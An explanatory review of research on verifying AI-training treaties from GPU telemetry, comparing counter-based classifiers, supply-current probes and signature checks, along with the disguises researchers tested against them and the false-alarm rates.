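When the readings are genuine, a GPU's own counters are the cheapest evidence a verifier can get, because the sensors are already in the chip. In a study published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested how well nine of these counters, read once a second, reveal disguised training. More detailed counters exist, but reading them slows the GPU down. WAVE, a system the study uses for comparison, reads 24 counters for each program on the GPU. It distinguishes kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but it increases running time by 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

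### Nine counters, 1,404 runs

The nine counters report GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the GPU's connection to the rest of the server. None of them measures how much arithmetic the GPU does. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, the documentation page for the two utilisation counters, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program on the GPU) was running. A GPU that always has a kernel running therefore reports 100%, even if most of its arithmetic units are idle. Memory utilisation is the percentage of time during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, regardless of how much data it moved.

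Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. The ordinary training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly by language models, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. (The paper's counts of workloads by category add up to 149 or 152 rather than 162, but this does not affect the detection rates.) The whole collection covers about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes per run, whereas a large training run lasts weeks.

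### From readings to a verdict

The detector works on 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings. For each window, it computes 166 features, or numbers that summarise the readings. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the mean, the spread and several percentiles, with 13 for each of the nine counters. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely power, utilisation or memory use follows its own values from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the slope of memory use, the strength of repeating cycles in the power, and the share of time the GPU is idle.

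Readings taken once a second cannot properly resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds. A small model's basic training cycle, which alternates between passes and updates, is often shorter than that, so the features can capture slower rhythms but not this cycle.

A random forest then combines the votes of 400 decision trees based on these features. Voting helps only if the trees differ, so each tree starts from its own random sample of the example windows. At every split, the algorithm compares about a dozen randomly chosen features and picks the feature and cut-off value that best separate training from other work. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one kind of work or just a few windows. A single tree fits accidents of its own sample, but the trees' errors differ and largely cancel when their votes are combined. Averaging the votes gives a probability of training, and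 the verifier can set the alarm threshold anywhere on that scale without retraining the forest.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried simpler methods, including logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights. It classified 89.8% of windows correctly, compared with 98.2% for the forest. The gap suggests the features are informative mainly in combination. For instance, uneven power may indicate training when memory use is steady but not when memory use is rising.

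The version proposed for actual use has two stages, each with its own forest. The first forest uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI. Absolute levels help here because AI models tend to fill a lot of memory and draw high power for long periods. If the work is AI, the second forest classifies it as training or inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed.

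Levels are left out partly because they depend on the hardware and the model, so a rule such as "above 500 W means training" might work on one GPU and fail on another. They are also easy to adjust. An operator that knew the usual power level of inference could run its training at that level to disguise it. If the classifier ignores levels, the operator has to change how the readings vary over time instead.

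Splitting the decision also prevents the vote for AI from being divided between training and inference. If a single forest gave training 32%, inference 32% and other work 36%, it would label the window as other work, although 64% of the vote was for AI.

The 98.2% figure may describe a single forest rather than this two-stage version, because the comparison it comes from refers to one decision over all 166 features.

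The detector worked well on new GPU models if its examples came from a variety of GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari left each of the nine GPU models out of the examples in turn and tested on it, accuracy was 100% for eight of them and above 99% for the B200. A detector fitted on only one consumer GPU often had accuracy below 50% on data-centre GPUs. A verifier would therefore need recordings from several GPU models, though perhaps not from every one.

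### Why the average load is not enough

A simpler detector could ignore time and check only whether the GPU is working in the way training requires. Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which plots the highest speed a chip can reach at each arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte moved). Training occupies a particular range of intensities.

Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and some of them fell in that range.

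| Work without training | Configurations | Position relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading prompts | 115 | Almost the same intensity in 32-bit numbers |
| Convolutional image models | 95 | Enter the range as the batch grows |
| Language models generating text | 30 | Stay limited by memory |
| Vision transformers | 19 | Enter the range even with one image at a time |
| Models in compressed number formats | 18 | Intensity shifts though the task stays the same |
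| Forward passes of a training program | 9 | The closest relative of training |

Of these 286 configurations, 101 fell within the training range, but Rahman and Tajdari picked them all as difficult cases, so that share is not an estimate for a real data centre. Their reference for training also used 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models in smaller formats, and using those would move the range. The overlap is still large enough to rule out a test based on intensity alone, and they conclude that a detector needs to use patterns over time.

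A separate paper, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, found such patterns in the power readings of a single GPU. Its detector learned only from training runs of Llama, a family of language models. It placed training runs of Qwen, another family, close to those examples, and placed inference and the training of an image model further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary.

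Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was still 98.15% accurate when they shortened the window to five seconds, which fits less well with this conclusion. Five readings per counter can show little of a pattern over time, so the classifier probably relied heavily on absolute levels for most of their workloads. Patterns would then matter mainly when training and inference overlap, and an evader would look for those same cases.

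### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari played both sides in their five rounds of attack and retraining, and wrote 20 families of evasion strategy along the way.

| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by the detector as it stood | Caught after retraining, with the tested strategy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulated utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
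| 3 | Training that resembles inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Evasion across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box evasion | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Retraining the forest on an evasion strategy always raised its detection rate for that strategy to 100%, which shows only that it can detect strategies it was trained on. Retraining did not reliably help against the next strategy. In round 3, the detector retrained in the first two rounds caught 48–57% of the new disguised jobs, slightly less than the 52–60% caught by the original detector, which was trained without examples of evasion. Rahman and Tajdari responded by adding features, including cumulative energy and the correlation between power and memory. After round 5, they added features that describe how a job fills the GPU's memory when it starts.

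The last column comes from leave-one-strategy-out evaluation. The forest is trained on ordinary work and the other families of disguise (those from the same and earlier rounds, according to the appendix), then tested only on the family left out. This simulates an operator inventing a new disguise, and it is a much harder test than holding back a few runs of a familiar strategy.

Leaving a family out is still an easier test than the real situation, because the training examples often include close relatives of that family. For instance, the forest tested on white-box LoRA had been trained on examples of white-box training of full models. Rahman and Tajdari also designed some of the features in response to particular disguises, and leaving out a family's recordings doesn't remove the features designed to detect it. The results before retraining may be a better guide for a disguise that nobody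 has anticipated.

### Percentages that look alike

The paper contains several headline figures that readers can easily mix up.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.2% | Share of all windows, training and other work together, that the detector classified correctly |
| 95.2% | Average detection of 18 unseen families, without white-box evasion |
| 92.2% | Average detection of all 20 unseen families |
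| 99.6–100% | Detection of the four unseen multi-GPU families |
| 87.4% | Detection of unseen white-box training of full models |
| 42.6% | Detection of unseen white-box LoRA |

Gargiulo and Kulp confuse the two figures, citing 98.2% as the average over twenty unseen families including white-box attacks. The correct average is 92.2%.

The 98.2% is best read as accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and disguised work, where the detector had examples of similar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline from before anyone tried to evade the detector, but it is based on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, which must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised runs.

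The two averages give each family equal weight, so they depend on which strategies the researchers wrote. Fifteen of the 20 families had detection rates above 90%, many of them at or near 100%, but an operator would choose from the families with the lowest rates. Without access to the detector, its best option was a form of utilisation manipulation, which was detected 59.1% of the time. With access, which is arguably the normal case between rival states, its best option was white-box LoRA, which was detected 42.6% of the time.

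How bad a 42.6% detection rate is depends on whether it counts whole runs or the windows within them. Rahman and Tajdari compute it over the runs that use a strategy, which could mean either. If the detector missed 57% of runs entirely, an operator would have better than even odds of escaping detection. If it flagged 43% of the windows in every run, hidden training would soon stand out, because the detector flags only about 3% of permitted work. The figure also combines only three variants of the strategy, and an operator could use the one with the lowest detection rate.

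The multi-GPU result is the most encouraging for a verifier, since no one trains a frontier model on a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari explain it by the traffic between GPUs, which differs between training and inference, so the evader has more to disguise. They write that the detector learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. But NVLink traffic is not among the nine counters, so the detector can only have picked up its indirect effects, such as changes in power while the GPUs exchange data. None of the four multi-GPU families was a white-box strategy, so it is unclear how well the result would hold against an operator that knows the detector.

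### False alarms among 10,000 GPUs

The false-positive rate of 3.06% appears to be per 30-second window, like the accuracy reported beside it. At that rate, about 306 of 10,000 GPUs running only inference would be falsely flagged at any given moment. Each GPU produces a new window every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day, so together they would generate about 1.8 million false flags a day, too many for any inspectorate to follow up one by one.

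A verifier would instead raise an alarm only after repeated flags. Kimpson's work on supply current required three flags in five consecutive windows. If errors were independent across windows, this rule would cut the number of GPUs that meet the alarm condition at a given moment from 306 to about 3. If the same 306 GPUs look like training all day because of the particular models they serve, the rule would not reduce the number. The real number lies between these two, and the error rate per window is not enough to determine it. With this rule, Kimpson's classifier raised three false alarms in about half an hour of ordinary inference on one GPU.

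Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised work from all nine GPU models. This is compatible with false flags on 3.06% of windows only if the 100% counts whole runs, each classified by the majority of its windows. If so, the errors were scattered, and a verifier that waited for repeated flags would avoid most of them.

The permitted work included mining, rendering and idle GPUs as well as inference, so the rate for inference alone could be higher or lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test inference servers that handle many users at once. Most of the 10,000 GPUs would be running this kind of inference, which has the average power closest to that of training.

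### Energy, and what evasion costs

Rahman and Tajdari are confident in energy as a sign of training because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. They write that an evader can move this energy use around or train less, but cannot reduce it to the level of inference without giving up the weight updates.

Their design makes limited use of this constraint. Cumulative energy over a fixed window is the average power multiplied by the window's length, and average power is one of the levels that the forest for training and inference leaves out. They describe that forest as using only the shape and rhythm of the readings, which an operator can change without using less energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested the energy constraint directly and found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

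The paper measures how often the detector catches a disguise but not how much the disguise slows training, yet its conclusion calls mixing training with other work or idle time economically unviable at frontier scale. One family of disguises left the GPU idle up to 95% of the time, which would multiply a training run's GPU-hours by up to 20, and the detector still caught an average of 97.6% of that family without having seen it before. There is no comparable figure for white-box LoRA, the disguise that worked best.

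### Eight GPUs and standard software

All the experiments ran on single servers with at most eight GPUs, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to be at least as distinctive because they require so much communication, but they have not tested this. They also used only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. To classify work on AI chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, a verifier would have to find equivalent counters on each chip and collect new examples.

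Their evaders were also less capable than a state would be. They wrote every disguise in PyTorch, a standard programming framework that calls ready-made kernels to do the arithmetic. An operator that writes its own kernels can control how each operation uses the chip, so it could change the readings in ways that none of the 20 families did. Large AI developers already employ engineers who write custom kernels to speed up training.

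## The optimizer update in the GPU's supply current

Readings taken once a second cannot show the separate phases of a training step. The shortest phase, the optimizer update, may last only a few hundredths of a second. Gargiulo and Kulp looked for it by sampling the GPU's supply current about ten million times a second. Their probe measures only this current, while the GPU's own counters report nine quantities, but the probe captures much faster changes.

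### How the coil senses a current

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil bent into a loop around the wire. When the current changes, so does its magnetic field, and the changing field induces a voltage in the coil. *High Performance Rogowski Current Transducers* (2000) gives its output as

E = H × dI/dt,

where E is the voltage, dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and H is a constant that depends on the coil's cross-section and its number of turns per metre. The loop does not have to be circular, which helps in a crowded server. It also puts no noticeable load on the circuit, so the GPU runs just as it would without the probe.

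A Rogowski coil's voltage follows changes in the current, so a circuit has to integrate it (add it up over time) to recover the current itself, as IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)* explains. The probe in this experiment gives 50 millivolts per ampere and is less sensitive below 34 Hz. If the current drops and stays low, the output also drops, but it drifts back towards zero within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

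The probe would therefore register a 50-millisecond drop in power mainly at its start and end. In between, it records how strongly the current fluctuates around its average. The dip that reveals an optimizer update is a weakening of these fluctuations, so its depth does not measure how far the power fell.

### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the coil around the positive wires of the supply cable of one H200 NVL. The card also draws some current through its slot, which the coil doesn't measure. Kimpson notes the same limitation in his own similar set-up. A trial at 100 million samples a second showed little of interest above 1 MHz, so they made the main recordings, each five seconds long, at 10 million samples a second.

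| Work on the GPU | Models or programs | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 17 | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning | 17 | 170 |
| LoRA | 17 | 170 |
| Training with gradient accumulation | 17 | 170 |
| Non-AI work | 25 | 250 |
| Disguised training, four classes | 17 each | 680 |

Fine-tuning is training that starts from an already trained model, and full fine-tuning updates all of its weights. With gradient accumulation, the GPU processes several small batches before each update. The 17 language models come from different families and have 4 to 21 billion weights. The GPU loaded the model afresh for every recording, so the detector could not learn to recognise a particular session.

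Two features of this collection probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The non-AI programs each repeat a single operation, such as sorting, copying or matrix multiplication, while a real scientific program mixes many. The inference recordings also seem to cover only the GPU reading prompts, since the paper gives a text length of 512 tokens for all the AI work but no length for generated answers. An inference server spends much of its time generating answers, and its current may look quite different while it does.

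### Why the update stands out

The update has to go through everything the optimizer stores. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with Adam takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the weights, the gradients and two running averages, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. Reading most of these numbers and writing many of them back moves about 240 GB, at the 30 bytes per weight assumed earlier. An H200 moves about 4,800 GB per second, so the update takes about 50 milliseconds, while the arithmetic units are almost idle.

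Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured an update time of 12.5 milliseconds for a model of this size, but they had divided the model among several GPUs, each of which updated only its own slice. Their compressed optimizer cut the 16 bytes to 7 but shortened the update only to 11.5 milliseconds, so using less memory does not necessarily make the update much faster.

A GPU usually draws less power while it waits for memory. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides power recordings of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with ten readings a second. In the inference runs, the GPU drew less power while generating answers, which is limited by memory bandwidth, than while reading prompts. Ten readings a second are too few to isolate a 50-millisecond optimizer update, but power should also drop during the update because it too waits for memory.

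The coil measurements show that the current also becomes smoother during the update. A likely reason is that each layer of the model alternates between heavy matrix multiplications and much lighter operations, so the current keeps jumping during the forward and backward passes, whereas the update applies the same few operations to one block of weights after another. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the quiet phase to the memory limit without examining individual operations, so this explanation for the smoother current remains a guess.

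Each layer takes milliseconds to run, which also helps explain why the signal is so slow by the standards of electronics. For a batch of eight 512-token texts in a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, the forward pass needs about 6.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which takes 0.16 seconds at 400 trillion FLOP per second. Each layer then takes about 5 milliseconds, so the layer pattern repeats about 200 times a second. If a layer contains ten or so large operations, the GPU runs about 2,000 of them a second. Capacitors and voltage regulators on the card smooth out much faster changes before they reach the cable.

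The recordings are consistent with this estimate. Frequencies above 20 kHz accounted for only 0.39% to 1.47% of the signal's fluctuation, depending on the phase. Kimpson found 99.3% of the fluctuation below 20 kHz in a training recording from the same type of GPU. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz, close to the rate at which the layers repeat.

### Recognising unfamiliar models

The detector is a two-stage random forest, like the one Rahman and Tajdari built for the GPU's counters. Of its 30 features, 22 describe the spectrum. The other eight describe how the strength of the fluctuations changes over time, including how regularly the pattern repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current.

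To test the detector on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the model families into five groups and tested the detector on each group after training it only on the other four. It correctly classified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time, since 510 of the 930 recordings were training.

They also report the macro-averaged F1 score, which such a detector could not inflate by favouring the largest class. For each class, precision P is the share of recordings with that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of recordings in the class that receive the label. The F1 score combines them as

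F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the macro average gives the three classes equal weight. Always answering "training" would score 0.24, and the detector scored 0.955.

Much slower recording gave nearly the same results.

| Samples per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

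A recorder can capture frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so the slowest setting, 38,000 samples a second, covers everything up to 19 kHz, where nearly all the signal lies. Accuracy was higher at this setting than at twice the rate, which suggests that differences of two or three points are partly chance. The slowest setting also reduces the recordings from one GPU from 1.7 TB to 6.6 GB a day, which would make the recorder much cheaper. However, this comparison of sampling rates covered only undisguised work.

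### Four classes of disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as the operator and disguised training as inference in four ways. They made 170 recordings of each class, ten for every model. In this scenario, the verifier sees only the supply current, and the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU.

The table shows how much of the training each of three versions of the detector caught. The ordinary detector had seen no disguised training. One hardened detector had seen examples of every class except the one tested. The other had seen examples of all four classes, but none from the model tested.

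| Training | Ordinary detector | Hardened, new class | Hardened, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Restructured optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |

Three of the four disguises did little to fool a detector trained on examples of the others. Diluted LoRA, which combines small weight updates with a lot of inference, was much harder to detect. The detector performed better on new models than on new disguises, so a verifier would gain more from collecting examples of more disguises than from recording more models.

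The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals. To compute one, researchers draw 17 families at random from the 17 they have, allowing repeats, and average their detection rates. They do this many times, and the interval holds the middle 95% of the averages. A range of 48–88% is therefore the uncertainty in the average over model families, and the detection rate for a single family can lie outside it.

For diluted LoRA, the wide interval shows that the detector performed unevenly across families. The average detection rate is near 68%, with a margin of 20 points. The margin would be about 7 points if the 170 recordings were independent, and about 22 if the detector caught every recording of some families and none of the others, so the real results must be fairly close to the second case. The detection rate for an operator's particular model could therefore be near 100% or near zero, and the operator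 could find out which by testing it.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which used the GPU's counters, detected a comparable disguise 42.6% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes such evasion much harder, but the evidence for this is weak for the forest alone. The two teams wrote their disguises separately, and Rahman and Tajdari let their evader study the classifier, which should lower the detection rate. Yet their figure is only about five points below the bottom of the 48–88% range.

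### A rule for a single event

In diluted LoRA, the optimizer update takes up about 1% of the recording, or 50 milliseconds out of five seconds. The forest's features summarise the whole recording, so the inference around the update swamps it. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the quietest moment. It measures the strength of the fluctuations in frames of half a millisecond, averages them over 20 milliseconds at a time, and calculates

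dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median over the recording).

If the fluctuations usually have a strength of 1 ampere and fall to 0.32 amperes at the quietest point, the dip depth is 0.68, the median for diluted LoRA. A recording of uniform work has a dip depth close to zero. Adding inference cannot average the dip away, because the rule uses only the minimum.

The signal also dips when a GPU pauses, so the rule checks the spectrum of the dip as well. During an optimizer update, most of the remaining signal lies below 10 kHz, whereas higher-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone dominate when the GPU is idle. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training only if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal during the dip lies below 10 kHz. A recorder that took only 38,000 samples a second could not register the 500 kHz tone, so the cheap version of the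 probe might confuse updates with pauses.

| Detection of diluted LoRA | Ordinary detector | Hardened, new class | Hardened, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest alone | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Forest and dip rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

With the rule added, even the forest trained without examples of disguised training detected more diluted LoRA than the hardened forest did without the rule. The hardened forest had to learn from such examples, while the rule is based only on the knowledge that training updates the weights and that the supply current goes quiet during this particular update. This is good evidence for building detectors around events that training requires.

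However, the figures with the rule are a weaker test than the figures for a new class, because Gargiulo and Kulp introduced the rule to catch diluted LoRA after the forest had missed it. They set its threshold without using the disguised recordings, but they already knew which disguise the rule had to catch. Nobody has yet tested the rule independently on this disguise. Kimpson later tried the forests on other recordings, but none were of diluted LoRA.

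The rule also adds false alarms on new recordings. Its threshold is the lowest value at which it relabels none of the permitted recordings that the forest correctly classified as inference, so it cannot add false alarms on those recordings. When Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary detector and by 2.5 points for the detector hardened against the other three classes. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were diluted LoRA and the rest were permitted, the rule would raise the number caught from roughly 68 to 99 and add about 250 false alarms.

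Real inference servers might trigger it more often. Wang and colleagues describe steady serving as alternating repeatedly between reading prompts and generating answers. If the signal the coil picks up is as weak during answer generation as during the optimizer update, a short period of generation between long prompts would produce a dip during permitted work. Recordings of a busy server would show whether this happens, and they would be easy to make.

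### What the disguises cost

All four disguises slowed training down. Gargiulo and Kulp define the throughput penalty as

penalty = 100% × (1 − tokens per second with the disguise / tokens per second without it),

where the baseline is undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model. The count includes only tokens from real training. They tabulate the penalty for four of the 17 models.

| Disguise | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B |
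|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured update | 55.8% | 54.7% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| Throttling | 39.1% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Dilution with inference | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| Diluted LoRA | 69.3% | 64.7% | 61.9% | 33.8% |

A higher penalty did not reliably make training harder to detect. Restructuring the update of the 4-billion-weight model reduced throughput by more than half, yet even the ordinary detector caught that class every time. For GPT-OSS 20B, diluted LoRA reduced throughput by 33.8%, less than throttling or dilution, which are easier to detect. The detection rates are averages over all 17 families, so they do not show whether GPT-OSS 20B was among the harder ones to detect.

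The choice of baseline matters most for diluted LoRA. Undisguised LoRA is much faster than full fine-tuning, and diluted LoRA loses throughput to the inference that hides it. If undisguised LoRA trains 1.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning, as the approximate counts of 4N and 6N FLOP per token suggest, then diluted LoRA, at 30.7% of the full fine-tuning rate, runs at about 20% of the undisguised LoRA rate. An operator that wanted LoRA would therefore lose about 80% of its throughput. An operator that wanted full fine-tuning would lose 69.3% and also get a more limited kind of training, which the table does not count.

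These are losses of speed on one GPU. Converting them into compute requires further assumptions, such as whether the inference used as cover is useful in itself. If customers pay for that inference, part of the lost throughput still earns money.

### From one card to a large training run

All the recordings come from a single H200, so even another H200 could give somewhat different results. Gargiulo and Kulp find it encouraging that Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked on GPU models it was not trained on, but that detector used different measurements. They also say that their four disguises are not a comprehensive test of what an adversary could do. None of the disguises was designed in response to the dip rule. An operator allowed to inspect the detector would know the rule before choosing how to train, and the 98–100% result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would work in that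 case.

Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update. Where gradient accumulation made the steps too long, Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of small batches per update so that a full cycle fit into five seconds. A real operator has no reason to do this. If updates came every ten seconds, about half of all five-second recordings would contain no update for the forest or the rule to detect.

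A verifier could respond by recording continuously, since the update has to come eventually. But a day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so an extra false-alarm rate of 2.5% would produce 432 more false flags per GPU per day. Here too, the verifier would have to combine evidence from many windows.

Scale could also change the signature. In large runs, each GPU often updates only its own slice of the weights. If 8,000 GPUs share the update of a model with 400 billion weights, each handles 50 million weights and moves about 1.5 GB, which takes an H200 about 0.3 milliseconds. A dip that short would almost vanish in the rule's 20-millisecond average. The GPUs also exchange gradients and new weights around the update, and they may sit idle for much longer while they wait for the network. A rule for large runs might have to look for that pause instead, which can't be measured on a single GPU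 because it has no others to wait for.

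## Checking a GPU against recordings of its declared work

Detectors that look for training can miss forms of it that do not resemble their examples. A verifier can instead check whether the GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier records the GPU's current while it runs the declared work under supervision, and later flags any current that departs from those recordings, whether or not it looks like training. This is called a signature check, and it can work without examples of forbidden work.

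### Matching one signature instead of avoiding another

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The operator would run its most common permitted workloads, such as answering questions with a particular model on a particular cluster, while inspectors confirmed that the chips were running that code and recorded their power draw and network traffic. The inspectors would then lose access to the code, and would return only if later readings stopped matching the recordings or the operator introduced a new kind of work. A model should load a chip in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could make their recordings with harmless data and never read sensitive data.

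Their first argument for the check is that an ordinary classifier may be easy to fool. If training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%, an operator can match inference on this measure by slowing its training to 20%. The training then takes twice as long, which a state might well accept. A training detector can be fooled by making the work look like anything other than training, such as video rendering or a physics simulation. A signature check is more demanding because the disguised work has to look like the one workload the operator declared, in every feature the verifier measures, while still training a model.

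The operator writes the declaration, which determines how narrow that target is. An operator could declare a permitted workload that resembles training, or declare so many workloads that almost any reading matches one of them. The verifier therefore needs some control over what the operator may declare.

### Learning what declared work looks like

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tested a signature check on signals measured outside the chip, so he ran one and published it in November 2026. He clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared work was generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle. The other runs contained ordinary training, non-AI programs and five classes of disguised training: time-sharing with inference, co-location (running at the same time as inference), altered timing, padding and a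 lowered power limit. Most runs lasted about 15 minutes, and some much longer, so hidden training could start and stop during permitted work, as it might in practice.

He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current. He adapted the features from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen theirs to separate training from inference. So although he fitted the detector without any recordings of training, its features reflect prior knowledge of what training looks like.

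The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate one window from the rest. As *RIFT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, describes the method, each tree starts from a random sample of the examples. The algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample, and divides the sample there. It then divides each part in the same way. A window in the middle of a dense cluster takes many cuts to isolate, while an unusual one takes few. The score is

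s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the number of cuts a window takes, averaged over all the trees, and c is the average number for a random tree of that size. A window that takes c cuts scores 0.5, and a higher score means that the window is less like the declared work.

Kimpson fitted 500 trees to 680 windows of declared work, covering about 57 minutes. The GPU was generating answers in half of the windows, reading prompts in a quarter and idle in a quarter. With the software's default of 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2.

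He set the forest's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for 340 windows from another day, half answer generation and half idle. Separate recordings matter because a forest tends to give lower scores to the windows it was fitted to than to new windows of the same work. The threshold was 0.629, which corresponds to an average of about 6.9 cuts.

In continuous use, the monitor scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold and ends after five consecutive windows score below it.

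### What it caught

The forest flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of the windows in each of the other four classes. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings he had used while developing the method, so they are weaker evidence than the results from a separate test day. On that day he used time-sharing to hide 192 episodes of training inside declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor caught all the other 188.

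The median delay was 3.0 seconds, about the shortest the alarm rule allows, because three windows must exceed the threshold and a new window arrives once a second. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. Those 47 count as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. None of the 188 episodes was co-located, so the monitor's performance over time is known only for time-sharing.

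The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated answers for less than half an hour and read no prompts on the test day. The monitor raised no alarms while the GPU was generating answers, but in so short a test that is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU. Even the rate observed while the GPU was idle, one alarm in 8.35 hours, would give about 1,200 alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs. Recording a busy inference server for a few weeks would narrow the estimate considerably.

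The monitor caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson set the share of threshold windows above the cut-off anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. Permitted and hidden work had similar scores, though, with declared windows ranging from 0.39 to 0.68 and training and non-AI work from 0.66 to 0.71. The overlap came only from the first window of each answer-generation run, which suggests that starting a workload looks different from running it. The disguised run that was hardest to detect was one of the three co-located runs, with a lowest window score of 0.658. That window took about 6.2 cuts on average to isolate, compared with 6.9 at the threshold.

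An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran non-AI programs, which was correct because nobody had declared them. The score doesn't distinguish undeclared training from other undeclared work, because all the cuts lie within the range of the declared examples. A window just outside that range on some feature ends up in the same branch as a window far outside it, so very different kinds of undeclared work get similar scores. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation.

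### Loud and silent failures

The check's reliability depends on two sets of reference recordings, one used to fit the forest and the other to set the threshold. Kimpson tested how the check performs when declared work is missing from one or both sets.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Co-located training flagged | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
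| Answers, prompts, idle | Answers, idle | 100% | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Answers | Answers | 100% | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Answers | Answers, idle | 0% | None | Silent |

In the second row, the forest's training data included no idle GPU, so it flagged an idle GPU as suspicious. The monitor is useless while this failure lasts, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and can record the missing work.

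The case in the third row is more dangerous. The forest still gives idle windows high anomaly scores, but they now make up half of the threshold recordings. The 95th percentile therefore falls among the idle scores, and the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes on the test day and raised no alarm on declared work, so from outside it looked the same as a working monitor. Inspectors could cause this failure by accident if they left an idle GPU out of the recordings used to fit the forest but included one when setting the threshold.

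An operator can also cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the detection threshold. Once ordinary training made up about 5% of these recordings, detection of the hardest co-located run fell to zero. This happens because the verifier sets the threshold so that 5% of the recordings score above it, and that much contamination puts the threshold among the training scores. A verifier that allows only 1% above the threshold, to reduce false alarms, can tolerate even less contamination.

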